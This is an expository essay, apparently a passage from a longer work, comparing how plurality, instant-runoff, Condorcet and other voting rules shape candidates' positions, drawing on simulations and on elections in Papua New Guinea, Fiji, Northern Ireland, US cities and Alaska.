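Under plurality, two candidates who care only about winning should both stand at the median, since either could beat a rival who moved away from it. With a third candidate, the median is no longer safe. If all three stand there, each gets a third of the vote. A candidate who then moves slightly to the right wins with just under half the vote, taking nearly everyone on the right while the other two split the rest.

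If three candidates stand at the median and one moves slightly away, the mover loses under IRV. One of the two who stayed is eliminated, and the other picks up those votes and beats the mover with just over half the vote. The mover also loses under a Condorcet method, because a majority prefers either of the candidates at the median.

The political scientist Gary Cox compared such incentives across many voting rules in the late 1980s. Cox (1990), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, divides the rules roughly into those that mostly draw candidates towards the centre and those that mostly push them outwards. ("Centripetal" here refers only to the middle of the voters' scale, not to Horowitz's bargains between communities.)

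Myerson explains Cox's main result with a family of points systems. With *K* candidates, a ballot gives *s*(1) = 1 point to its first choice, *s*(*K*) = 0 to its last, and between 0 and 1 point, inclusive, to each of the others. A candidate who moves up from place *j* to place *j* − 1 on a ballot gains *s*(*j* − 1) − *s*(*j*) points. Under plurality, a candidate gains points only by moving from second place to first. When each voter votes against one candidate, a candidate gains points only by moving out of last place. Under Borda's system, every step up gains the same number of points.

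To see how this affects positions, suppose there are only two policies, Left and Right, and a share *Q* of voters prefer Left. Cox's threshold is the largest *Q* at which all the candidates can still safely choose Right:

*T* = (*s*(1) + *s*(2) + … + *s*(*K*)) / *K*.

The proof is that a candidate who alone switches to Left gets one point from each Left voter and none from anyone else, an average of *Q* points per voter. The average over all the candidates is always *T*. If *Q* is below *T*, the switcher is below average, and the others, who split the remaining points equally, are all ahead.

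| Rule | Threshold | With five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/*K* | 20% |
| Borda, approval | 1/2 | 50% |
| Voting against one candidate | (*K* − 1)/*K* | 80% |

Under plurality with five serious candidates, a bloc of just over a fifth of the voters is enough to support a candidate of its own. A candidate in Myerson's budget example could win by favouring a third of the voters for the same reason. If voters instead vote against one candidate, the fault is the opposite, because all five candidates can ignore the wishes of up to 80 percent of voters. Myerson therefore considers one half the ideal threshold.

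If voters are sincere, the threshold is also one half under IRV, plurality top-two, Condorcet methods, STAR and approval top-two. A lone Left candidate with minority support may reach the final round of IRV or plurality top-two, but then loses it. Under STAR and approval top-two, Right candidates take both places in the runoff. The threshold therefore distinguishes plurality from the proposed replacements. It doesn't distinguish IRV from a Condorcet method, because with only two positions there is no middle candidate who could lose first-choice votes to both sides.

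Cox also finds that candidates feel a stronger pull to the centre when each voter has more votes, and when voters must use all of them. Bullet votes should therefore weaken the pull, and this matters a great deal in the newest simulations.

Party loyalty can give candidates a reason to court off-centre voters. *Centrifugal Incentives in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Merrill and Adams, 2002) studies a model in which votes depend on party identification and unmeasured influences as well as on policy. In this model, a Democrat gains little by moving towards people who will vote Republican anyway. The voters whom policy can still sway are more likely to lean towards the candidate's own party, and most of them are off-centre.

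Adams and Merrill (2006), in *Why Small, Centrist Third Parties Motivate Policy Divergence by Major Parties*, show that in plurality elections between parties that care about policy, a small centrist party can push the main parties further apart even when it has no chance of winning. One likely reason is that winning a voter from the main rival changes the margin by two votes, while winning one from the centrist party changes it by only one. A main party therefore gains less by moving towards the middle when a third party already stands there.

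### How many voters are left in the middle

*Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) examines when a median candidate wins under IRV. The model places one candidate at the median and draws a rival at random from the voters on each side. A Condorcet method would always elect the median candidate. IRV would too, unless that candidate finished last in the first round.

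Polarisation has two opposite effects on the median candidate's first-choice support. More extreme voters are less likely to put the median candidate first, but they also produce more extreme rivals, who leave a wider space in the middle. Atkinson and Ganz show that the result depends on which voters move. The table shows the result for a scale from −1 to 1, with the same change on both sides.

| Electorate | Chance that the median candidate wins under IRV |
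|---|---|
| Voters spread evenly | 33% |
| Half of those within 0.5 of the centre move out beyond 0.5 | 0% |
| Half of those between 0.5 and 0.75 from the centre move out beyond 0.75 | 43% |

In the second row, the median candidate can attract only voters less than halfway to a rival, which means those within 0.5 of the centre. Only a quarter of the electorate remains there, which is never enough. In the third row, moderate voters stay where they were and only the rivals become more extreme on average, so the median candidate does better than before.

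Atkinson and Ganz think the United States is closer to the second case. They cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Republicans more conservative than the median Democrat rose from 64 percent in 1994 to 95 percent in 2017. If the median candidate always drops out, IRV elects whichever partisan is closer to the median, as a two-candidate plurality election would.

Atkinson and Ganz also let the candidate in the middle move. The moderate can then sometimes survive by moving closer to one of the partisans, but as voters polarise, the position needed to survive becomes more extreme. If only one party's voters become more extreme, IRV favours the other party, and the average winner moves towards it.

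### Candidates who choose their positions

A 2023 simulation goes further and lets every candidate move. It compares IRV with minimax, a Condorcet method, and its author has argued for Condorcet methods elsewhere. Voters' positions follow a bell curve on a single scale, and each voter slightly misjudges where the candidates stand. Five candidates start at random positions and then look for better ones.

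The candidates want to win, but without giving up too much of what they believe. Measuring distance in standard deviations of the electorate, a candidate who starts at *x*₀ and moves to *x* has the payoff

*U* = max(0, 1 − |*x* − *x*₀| / 0.7) × P(win from *x*, given the rivals' positions).

A candidate with a 20 percent chance of winning at the starting point therefore has a payoff of 0.20. Moving by 0.28 would reduce the value of winning by 40 percent, so the candidate would move that far only if it raised the chance of winning above one in three. No candidate would move by 0.7 or more, because winning would then be worth nothing.

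The hard part is estimating a candidate's chance of winning from each position. Running new elections for every possible move would have taken too long, so the author trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated elections. For each election, the author removed each of the five candidates in turn and gave the network the positions of the other four, the position of the missing one, and whether that candidate had won. Adding a mirror image of every case doubled the total to a million examples. The network can estimate a candidate's chances at each of 21 positions. The candidates use these estimates to adjust their positions three times, with a smaller range of permitted moves each time, as in a campaign where late changes of position hurt a candidate's credibility more.

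Under minimax, nearly all the candidates move towards the median, and the winners cluster there. Under IRV, candidates avoid the centre and the winners form two groups, one on each side, even though most voters are in the middle. A candidate at the centre risks being caught between rivals on both sides. Candidates who start near a position from which a rival has successfully done this tend to copy it, hoping to inherit that rival's votes if the rival is eliminated first.

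The minimax winner was closer to voters, on average, than the IRV winner in 998 of 1,000 elections run with the same voters and starting positions under both rules. Counting how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner from the actual candidates would not show this difference, because the candidates have already moved away from the centre.

This simulation gives the strongest evidence that IRV changes where candidates stand, but the figure of two in 1,000 is less decisive than it looks because it measures how often minimax did better, not by how much. Once minimax's candidates have gathered near the median, an IRV winner slightly further out counts as a loss for IRV, just as one at the edge of the scale would.

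The outcome under IRV may also depend on where the candidates start. The simulation draws candidates from a narrower bell curve than the voters, rejects anyone more than 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, and rejects any group without a candidate at least 0.25 standard deviations out on each side. So the candidates never start bunched in the middle. The three-candidate example showed that, under IRV, none of them would have a reason to leave that position. The restriction is reasonable because real parties usually supply a candidate on each side.

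The simulation uses a single scale, but a newcomer can still bracket a central candidate when there are several issues. The newcomer stands on the line through that candidate and an existing rival, on the opposite side from the rival and slightly closer to the central candidate. If voters are spread symmetrically around the centre, first choices then split just as they would on one scale. With more candidates or an uneven electorate, a good position would be harder to find, and the simulation doesn't test that.

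Gathering at the median also creates a problem for minimax, because nearly identical candidates are more likely to produce a cycle. In the simulation, small differences in the candidates' personal appeal made cycles negligible. When cycles did occur, all the contenders were close to the median anyway.

### Electorates built from survey answers

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, hold the candidates' positions fixed and build more realistic electorates. All three have argued for Condorcet voting. They use data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey in which more than 50,000 Americans reported how strongly they identify with a party. They place voters on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, with strong Democrats in the leftmost fifth, weaker Democrats and people who lean Democratic in the next, voters with no leaning in the middle, and Republicans arranged in the same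 way on the right.

For each state, the simulation picks four voters at random as the candidates, matching the number who advance to Alaska's general election. Every voter ranks all four by distance, and the simulation finds the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner. It repeats this 100,000 times per state. (Foley's summary of the draft on Election Law Blog gives 250,000.) In every state, the Condorcet winner tends to be closer to the median than the IRV winner is, and the difference is largest where the distribution of voters has two separate peaks, as in Arizona.

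McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) have since rebuilt the model from the same survey in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*. They place voters by how liberal or conservative they call themselves, because a strong Democrat isn't necessarily far to the left, and some people on the far left don't feel attached to the party. In a two-peaked version with complete rankings, they find differences much like those in the original. Averaged over all the states, the Condorcet winner stands 0.101 from the median, the IRV winner 0.142 (41 percent further away), and the plurality winner 0.197.

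The "41 percent more extreme" figure corresponds to an average difference between the rules of 0.041 on a scale of length one. Survey respondents could choose among seven positions from "very liberal" to "very conservative", each about 0.143 wide, so the average difference is less than a third of one position.

Picking candidates at random from the voters is the weakest part of both models. The economists who developed this approach let people decide whether to run by weighing the cost against their chances. These two models leave out that decision, as well as parties and primaries. Real American politicians also seem to be drifting away from their voters. In their 2024 article, Atkinson and Ganz compare the ideology of congressional districts with the voting records of their members. In the Congress that began in 2009, a one-point difference between districts went with a 1.66-point difference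 between their members. In the Congress that began in 2023, it went with a 2.06-point difference. The two scales aren't comparable, so neither figure alone shows that members are more extreme than their districts, but the increase suggests that members have become more extreme relative to their districts.

### Ballots that stop early

McCune and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether Condorcet methods would keep their advantage if voters behaved more realistically. In American ranked-choice elections with three or four candidates and none far ahead, about 35 percent of voters typically rank only one. They simulated this in two ways. In one version, voters leave out any candidate who is too far from them on the scale. In the other, 34 or 35 percent of voters, chosen at random, rank only one candidate, and with four candidates another 20 percent rank two.

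In two further versions, voters rank every candidate. In one, people vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them, about one step on the seven-point scale. In the other, everyone votes but may misjudge each candidate's position by up to 0.14. A final version combines distance-based truncation, abstention and misjudgement. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median across all states, with four candidates and two-peaked electorates.

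| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet | IRV | How much further out IRV's winner is | Bucklin | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, accurate rankings | .101 | .142 | 41% | .105 | .122 |
| Leave out distant candidates | .144 | .148 | 3% | .137 | .157 |
| Stop at random | .129 | .152 | 18% | .110 | .127 |
| Stay at home if no candidate is close | .140 | .182 | 30% | .155 | .158 |
| Misjudge positions | .101 | .141 | 40% | .104 | .112 |
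| Distant candidates left out, abstention and misjudgement | .173 | .183 | 6% | .163 | .166 |

The gap between IRV and Condorcet methods almost disappears when voters leave distant candidates off their ballots. IRV winners move slightly further from the median, and Condorcet winners move away from it by more, so both end up at about the same distance.

Suppose, for example, that 41 voters stand at −0.35, 20 at the centre and 39 at 0.35, with one candidate at each position. If every voter ranks all three candidates, the centre candidate beats the left one by 59 to 41 and the right one by 61 to 39. If voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of their own position, the limit that McCune and colleagues use for four candidates, the centre candidate gets only 20 votes against each rival and loses to both. IRV eliminates the centre candidate in both cases.

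Voters who stop ranking at a random point do less damage, because many people at the ends of the scale still rank the centrist above the candidate on the far side. McCune and colleagues don't know which version is closer to real behaviour, and they give an example in which the distance limit looks wrong. A voter at −0.5, with candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, might well rank the candidate at 0.2 in order to oppose the one at 0.4. If many voters think this way, the nearly complete collapse in the second row exaggerates the problem.

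The number of candidates also makes a big difference. The next table shows how much further the IRV winner is from the median than the Condorcet winner is, for the five states that McCune and colleagues examine most closely, again with two-peaked electorates.

| State | Four candidates, complete rankings | Four, distant ones left out | Three candidates, complete rankings | Three, distant ones left out |
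|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 36% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| California | 41% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Michigan | 41% | 0% | 16% | 10% |
| South Carolina | 48% | 3% | 18% | 12% |
| Vermont | 14% | 1% | 5% | 4% |

With three candidates, the gap is smaller to begin with, but most of it remains. This is probably because the simulation lets voters rank candidates up to 0.37 away when there are three, a limit chosen because it produces about the right number of bullet votes. Few people then leave a candidate at the exact centre unranked, except those who call themselves very liberal or very conservative. With the four-candidate limit of 0.26, about two-thirds of the people who call themselves simply liberal or conservative also leave the centrist unranked.

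The conclusion that the difference "largely disappears" therefore applies best to elections with four finalists. Foley and Maskin's plan and Ohio's bill have only three finalists. Their pairwise ballots would also require voters to decide to skip a contest, whereas voters using a ranked ballot only have to stop ranking candidates.

### Where Borda and Bucklin do better

McCune and colleagues also tested two older rules, Borda and Bucklin. Borda's points system gives no points to candidates a voter leaves unranked. The Bucklin rule counts first choices, then adds second choices, then third, and so on until at least one candidate has majority support. The candidate with the most support at that point wins.

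With complete rankings, Condorcet winners are the closest to the median on average. But with two-peaked electorates, four candidates and all three kinds of realistic behaviour, a Condorcet method isn't the best of the five rules in any state. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, Bucklin comes first in 29 states, Borda in 21 and IRV only in Vermont. Bucklin's advantage probably comes from how it treats second choices. A centrist who is second on many ballots gains from each of them in the second count, even if the rest of the ballot is blank.

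However, the margins are small. Bucklin's average distance is .163 and Condorcet's is .173. The simulated voters also vote sincerely, which makes Borda's system look better because real voters could manipulate it. When McCune and colleagues leave people who call themselves "middle of the road" in the middle, instead of dividing most of them between the two sides, the three rules' average distances are almost equal, at .130 for Borda, .133 for Condorcet and .134 for Bucklin.

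That choice about the middle also affects the main comparison. With complete rankings and four candidates, it reduces IRV's extra distance from 41 to 22 percent in Michigan and from 36 to 12 percent in Alaska. We can't tell from the survey which treatment is right, because many people who call themselves moderate may hold a mixture of strong views.

Two rules can also elect different people even when their winners are about as far from the median on average. In Michigan, with the middle left in place and all the realistic features switched on, IRV and the Condorcet method choose different winners in about 35 percent of elections. IRV elects more candidates who are somewhat liberal or in the middle, and the Condorcet method elects more who are somewhat conservative.

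### What happens if campaigns respond

McCune and colleagues assume that voters' habits stay the same when the rule changes. They see no strong reason to expect longer rankings under a Condorcet method, since many people already stop early under IRV, where a second choice can't hurt the first. Campaigns might even encourage shorter rankings. In Alaska's 2022 special election, Palin asked her supporters to rank only her, and 36 percent did. If about 8,500 more had done so, Peltola would have beaten Begich head-to-head and won under a Condorcet method. To win, Palin would have needed to make Begich lose and also beat Peltola.

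For these reasons, Parsons and Hutchinson (2025) argue in *Reform for Realists* that the benefits of Condorcet methods are too uncertain to justify immediate use in government elections, particularly at state or federal level. They suggest studying private organisations first and then cities. McCune and colleagues are less sceptical and would like to see a Condorcet method adopted somewhere so that researchers could observe it.

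The simulations' results differ in large part because they hold different things fixed. With a bell-shaped electorate, fixed candidates and complete rankings, IRV and Condorcet winners are fairly close together. They are further apart if voters are polarised, as in the survey-based models, or if candidates move, as in the 2023 simulation, and closer again if voters leave distant candidates off their ballots. The simulation with moving candidates uses complete rankings, while McCune and colleagues combine incomplete rankings with fixed candidates. Buisseret and Prato (2022) let candidates choose platforms and voters rank only some candidates, but compare only plurality and IRV.

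A real Condorcet election would probably involve the untested combination, and it isn't obvious how that would turn out. If voters at the ends of the scale don't rank a centrist, candidates have less reason to move to the centre, as McCune and colleagues conclude. But if some candidates move inwards anyway, they come closer to more voters, who may then rank more of them. McCune and colleagues also mention that voters might rank only their favourite because the other candidates look the same.

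None of these simulations includes STAR or approval top-two, but the small example with 41, 20 and 39 voters suggests what might happen. Under STAR, the centrist needs an average of about 1.2 stars from the 80 voters at the ends to reach the runoff. If those voters leave the centrist blank, the blanks count as zero and the centrist finishes third, so STAR has much the same weakness as a Condorcet method. Under approval top-two, the centrist needs approval from a quarter of those 80 voters. The other three-quarters can approve only their own candidate in the first election and still choose the centrist in the second, when they see who the alternative is.

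## What elections have shown so far

Only elections can show whether politicians respond to the incentives found in simulations. IRV has by far the longest record. Condorcet methods have almost none in public elections, Eugene's voters rejected STAR, and approval top-two has decided just two mayoral races in St. Louis. Ogren expects candidates to reach across divisions more in places that adopt approval top-two or STAR than under IRV, but there is too little experience to check this. The record mostly tests the narrower claim that IRV gives candidates some reason to look beyond their base but only a weak reason to court committed opponents.

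Ogren compares that claim with the history of Papua New Guinea, Fiji and Northern Ireland, three divided societies. The elections had already taken place when Ogren ran the simulations, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

### Papua New Guinea

Papua New Guinea used IRV under Australian administration and switched to plurality at independence in 1975. In 2002 it adopted limited preferential voting, a form of IRV in which voters rank three candidates, and it has used this system in general elections since 2007.

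The country has many small communities and many candidates on each ballot, so even voters who like a candidate slightly more than the average voter does often belong to another community. In Ogren's ten-candidate simulations, courting such voters helps a candidate much more than courting the average voter under IRV, but not under plurality. This suggests that IRV should encourage cooperation between communities there.

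Papua New Guinea's first change, to plurality voting, fits this pattern. Ogren cites the anthropologist Alan Rumsey, who described "much stronger local polarization" afterward. Ogren also cites Reilly, who considers the country perhaps the most compelling case for preferential voting in a diverse society. But the rule changed just as the country became independent, so the polarization may have come partly from rival groups competing for control of the new state.

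The second change had no such complication, and its effects look smaller. Its supporters hoped for winners with broader mandates, less violence and more cooperation between candidates, according to Baker. Wood (2017) found that 76 percent of the winners in 2012 had already led on first choices. The other quarter or so had been behind, which seems reason enough for a candidate to seek second and third choices. Winners' shares of the vote also rose, but this is weak evidence of broader campaigning, because adding transfers raises the winner's total even if every candidate campaigns as before.

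Wood saw no sign of better government in the World Bank's indicators and thought the evidence on violence too patchy for a clear conclusion. Wood, Laveil and Kabuni (2022), in *What has limited preferential voting changed in Papua New Guinea?*, again found no large changes for better or worse, only smaller benefits and costs. FairVote's *Learning from Papua New Guinea's Election*, from a group that campaigns for IRV, emphasises their judgement that the rule has probably helped to reduce election violence. If so, a great deal remains. At least 50 people died in such violence in 2022, according to USIP's *Why Are Papua New Guinea's Elections Plagued with Problems?*

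Papua New Guinea's limit of three rankings may help explain the modest results. An average of 29 candidates stood for each seat in 2022, according to The Conversation, and many ballots will therefore run out of ranked candidates before the final round. Ogren's ten-candidate simulation has no such limit, so it probably overstates how much candidates there gain from voters outside their own community.

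Wood and Laveil (2019) report that some voters in Papua New Guinea's 2017 election also appear to have used their second and third choices to protest against the party of the prime minister, Peter O'Neill. He later announced that he wanted to return to plurality voting, citing the cost and length of the count. The country still used limited preferential voting in 2022.

### Fiji

Fiji has two main ethnic groups, indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians, and first used IRV in 1999. Mahendra Chaudhry became the country's first Indo-Fijian prime minister after that election, and a coup removed him the following year. In the second IRV election, in 2001, moderate parties won far fewer seats than would be expected from their first-choice votes. More votes transferred from moderate parties to extremist ones than the other way around.

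Horowitz and his critics Fraenkel and Grofman have argued for years about what to conclude from the evidence. Atsusaka and Landsman (2025) explain in *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?* that the critics dispute Horowitz's theory of vote pooling and hold that IRV does not always reduce polarisation.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Two communities each have a hardline and a moderate party:

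| Party | First choices |
|---|---|
| Hardliners of community A | 34% |
| Moderates of community A | 21% |
| Moderates of community B | 15% |
| Hardliners of community B | 30% |

Suppose every voter ranks their own community's two parties first, then the other community's moderates, then its hardliners. B's moderates drop out, and their votes pass to B's hardliners, who rise to 45 percent. A's moderates are now last, so their votes pass to A's hardliners, who win 55 to 45, even though A's moderates would have beaten every other party head-to-head.

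Now suppose B's moderates agree to rank A's moderates second. If at least 13 of the 15 percent do so, B's hardliners drop out instead, and A's moderates win by 66 to 34. This is the vote pooling Horowitz has in mind, but it requires nearly all of a moderate party's supporters to rank the other community's moderates above their own community's hardliners, before anyone else's lower choices count. A Condorcet method would elect A's moderates with or without the agreement.

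Fiji's ballot made it easier for parties to trade rankings, because voters could choose a party and let it decide the rest of their ranking. Party leaders therefore controlled the deals, which they might make to help moderates or to defeat a rival. This makes Fiji a poor test of how candidates court individual voters under ordinary IRV.

Ogren's simulations suggest that IRV should have encouraged moderation less in Fiji than in Papua New Guinea, because in Fiji the half of voters friendliest to a candidate came mostly from the candidate's own ethnic group. The simulations give no clear prediction beyond that. The election record is consistent with the predicted difference between the two countries, but almost any disappointing result in Fiji would have been too.

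### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland elects several members from each district by the single transferable vote. In Ogren's simulations, candidates have almost no reason to court opponents under that rule, and Ogren concludes that the rule probably played no significant part in bringing lasting peace.

The timing supports this. Ogren cites Paul Mitchell's finding that the two communities hardly ever pooled votes before the 1998 Belfast Agreement but did so to some extent afterwards. Peace may therefore have made transfers possible, rather than the other way round. Reilly disagrees, and thinks that seeking lower rankings was instrumental in making Sinn Féin and other parties less extreme. Bogaards thinks the effect of the voting rule can't be separated from that of the power-sharing government that came with the agreement.

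Coakley and Fraenkel, in *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting*, compared vote transfers and seat shares in these three places and in Estonia, Sri Lanka, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Southern Rhodesia. They found little evidence to support the hopes people had for preferential voting around 2000.

### Campaign tone in American cities

Research on American cities more often finds a benefit, but it usually measures how polite campaigns are. Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey (2016) asked voters in IRV cities and similar plurality cities about their local campaigns, and voters in the IRV cities reported less negativity. McGinn (2020) analysed the language of mayoral debates, Kropf (2021) analysed the language of candidates' own campaign messages, and both found a more positive tone under IRV. Ogren's summary of the three studies gives the direction of their results but not the size.

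Surveys and texts agree, which makes it more likely that IRV improves the tone. However, the cities chose their own voting rules, and places that adopt IRV may already have had friendlier politics. One party also dominates many of these cities, so rivals in a mayoral race often have similar politics.

That matters because a campaign can become more civil without any candidate courting the voters who like them least. Suppose Red, in the running example, would attack Purple ten times and Blue ten times under plurality. Under IRV, Red stops attacking Purple in the hope of winning second choices from Purple's supporters. Red's attacks fall by half, and a survey or an analysis of speeches would show a more civil campaign. But Blue's supporters, who like Red least, still hear ten attacks on their candidate.

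A Condorcet method might even look worse by this measure. Purple would be Red's dangerous rival, so Red would need some of Blue's supporters to prefer Red to Purple. Red might therefore speak more gently about Blue's community while attacking Purple more often. A better study would record who attacks whom, and whether the target's supporters were likely to rank the attacker second or last.

### Racially polarised voting

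Atsusaka and Landsman looked instead at whether voters of different races support different candidates (in Drutman and Strano, *Evaluating the Effects of Ranked-Choice Voting*, 2022). They collected data on contested mayoral elections from 1990 to 2020 in the 60 largest cities of California's Bay Area. Four of those cities, San Francisco, Oakland, San Leandro and Berkeley, had switched from plurality to IRV.

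Ballots are secret, so Atsusaka and Landsman had to estimate how each racial group voted:

1. For IRV elections, they sorted the ranked ballots into three blocs with similar preferences. For plurality elections, the blocs were the supporters of the winner, the runner-up and everyone else.
2. They combined local voting results with population data to estimate how each racial group divided among the blocs.
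3. They scored each election from 0, if all groups voted alike, to 1, if they supported entirely different candidates.

Voting in the four cities was less polarised than in the others even before they adopted IRV, and polarisation did not detectably fall afterwards. The result held when Atsusaka and Landsman accounted for each city's racial make-up and segregation, and when they sorted the ballots in other ways. It also held when they accounted for three conditions that theorists consider necessary for IRV to help: voters favour candidates of their own group, no group dominates, and voters prefer moderates.

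Only four cities switched, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. Average polarisation was slightly lower after the change, but by too little to rule out chance. The study also measures votes rather than campaigning, so it would not show whether candidates courted other groups without success. Even so, it counts against any claim that IRV quickly breaks down racial voting.

The other papers in the collection had similar findings. Drutman and Strano describe the effects of IRV across all 15 as mostly "null to small", though more often good than bad. Of the two studies that tested whether IRV favours moderate candidates, one found that it did and the other found no difference. These results roughly match Ogren's figures, which suggest that switching to IRV would have no dramatic effect in most of the United States.

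### What real ranked ballots show

Ballots from IRV elections can also show how often there was a Condorcet winner. The most useful counts leave out elections in which a candidate won a majority of first choices, because that candidate would win under both IRV and any Condorcet method.

Foley and Maskin cite two studies. Graham-Squire and McCune examined 185 American elections between 2002 and 2022, and Nicholas Stephanopoulos examined 155 elections in New South Wales between 2015 and 2023. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) have since examined larger collections that are not limited in this way.

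| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, no first-round majority | 185 | 183 |
| New South Wales, no first-round majority | 155 | 154 |
| United States, Todd and Volić | 538 | 536 |
| Scotland, Todd and Volić | 1,070 | 1,056 |

Cycles are therefore rare, but *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) describes one from a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. Yusra Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon, Gordon would have beaten Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab in the final IRV round by 4,056 votes to 4,037.

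These figures don't measure how often IRV failed to elect a Condorcet winner when there was one. The best-known American cases are Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022. Two failures in the 183 elections in the first row would be about one in 90. McCune and Wilson, who studied 401 American and 325 Australian elections, identify two more from 2021: a council election in Moab, Utah, which filled more than one seat, and the mayoral race in Hunters Hill, a suburb of Sydney. They looked for winners who were also weak by some other measure, so their list may not be complete.

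Hunters Hill may also be the one exception in New South Wales, which Foley and Maskin describe as a mayoral race without a Condorcet winner. If it is the same race, McCune and Wilson's account implies it was a centre squeeze rather than a cycle.

On the ballots voters actually cast, IRV and a Condorcet method would nearly always elect the same person. This is evidence against the expectation that a Condorcet method would transform who holds office. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a Condorcet method would change how candidates campaign, because a front-runner might have to court opposing voters under that method just to keep winning.

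### Centrists who never ran

Foley and Maskin reply that ballots list only the people who chose to run. A centrist who expects to lose under the existing rule will stay out, so researchers can't count that defeat by studying ballots. They cite three senators who did not run again: Rob Portman of Ohio in 2022, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona in 2024. They expect many such people to run under a Condorcet method.

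Their figures for Portman are only a guess, and they assume that every voter ranks all three candidates. Portman beats J.D. Vance by 54 to 46 only because all supporters of the Democrat, Tim Ryan, who make up 38 percent of the electorate, rank Portman second. (The stated result for Portman against Ryan is 60 to 40, but the listed rankings add up to 62 to 38.)

Real voters might not all rank a second choice. In Alaska's August 2022 election, 31 percent of Mary Peltola's supporters ranked nobody second. If the same share of Ryan's supporters had done so, Portman would have lost to Vance by 46 to 42, and Vance would have been the Condorcet winner. McCune and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations. Peltola's supporters had little reason to rank a second choice, though, since she was sure to reach the final round. Ryan's supporters would have had more reason under a Condorcet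 method, and Foley and Maskin's pairwise ballot would have included a direct choice between Portman and Vance.

The argument about missing centrists is a good reason to be cautious about the ballot studies, but it doesn't establish how many centrists are missing or how they would have done. Polls that included them would provide some evidence, but the best evidence would come from seeing who runs after a place changes its voting rules.

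### Alaska since 2022

Alaska is the closest example, although it adopted IRV rather than a Condorcet method. Since 2022, all candidates have run in a single primary in which each voter picks one, and the top four have advanced to a general election that uses IRV. A moderate therefore no longer has to win a party primary to reach the general election.

In *Alaska's New Electoral System*, Reilly, Lublin and Wright (2023) judged the system's first year a success, with more choice for voters, more accommodating campaigns and generally more moderate winners than the old rules would probably have produced. Twelve races that year, including those for both houses of Congress, depended on second choices, so candidates had good reason to seek them.

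In *Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform* (2025), Wright, Reilly and Lublin compared contests between the same candidates before and after the reform, surveyed candidates about their views, and examined the coalitions that formed in the state legislature. More extremists ran than before, but the winners were more likely to be centrists willing to work with the other party.

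This is the most direct evidence that a change of rules has affected more than American politicians' manners. But the primary and the counting method changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much IRV contributed. A moderate who no longer fears a primary challenge might behave the same way under plurality top-two. The evidence also comes from a single legislature, and Reilly has long argued for preferential voting.

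Alaska may also be unusually suited to the reform. R Street's *Evaluating the Effects of the Top-Four System in Alaska* (2023) notes that the state votes Republican for president but tends to favour moderates who defy their national party. Sixty-three percent of Alaskans think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and the state's legislature already relied on coalitions between the parties before the reform. Ogren expects IRV to do more good in Alaska than elsewhere in the country because more of the voters worth courting are moderate.

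The first attempt to repeal the system, in 2024, failed by 743 votes after a recount, 160,973 to 160,230. The second, in November 2026, failed by 18,655 in the unofficial count of November 13, as Percival reported. Supporters of repeal complained that long-shot candidates reached the general election and that stronger ones withdrew after the primary. If a party's weaker candidates withdraw and only two serious contenders remain, lower rankings stop mattering, and candidates have much the same incentives under IRV as under plurality.

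The ballot in Alaska's 2026 Senate race included both the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, and a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. The New York Times reported that operatives aligned with Peltola, the Democratic candidate, had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied knowing about it or taking part. Such a candidate can cost a namesake the election under plurality, but under IRV anyone who ranked the teacher first could still help the senator by ranking him second.

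Lower rankings did not count because Peltola won a majority of first choices. *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) reports that she received 50.1 percent to the senator's 45.8 in the certified result. The other Sullivan had fewer than 5,000 votes in the nearly complete count, far too few to close the gap of 12,521.

Donald Trump carried Alaska by 13.1 points in 2024, so Peltola probably needed many votes from people who often vote Republican. But *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) describes a campaign that was mostly about the cost of living. A Democrat would also have had to win over the same people under plurality.
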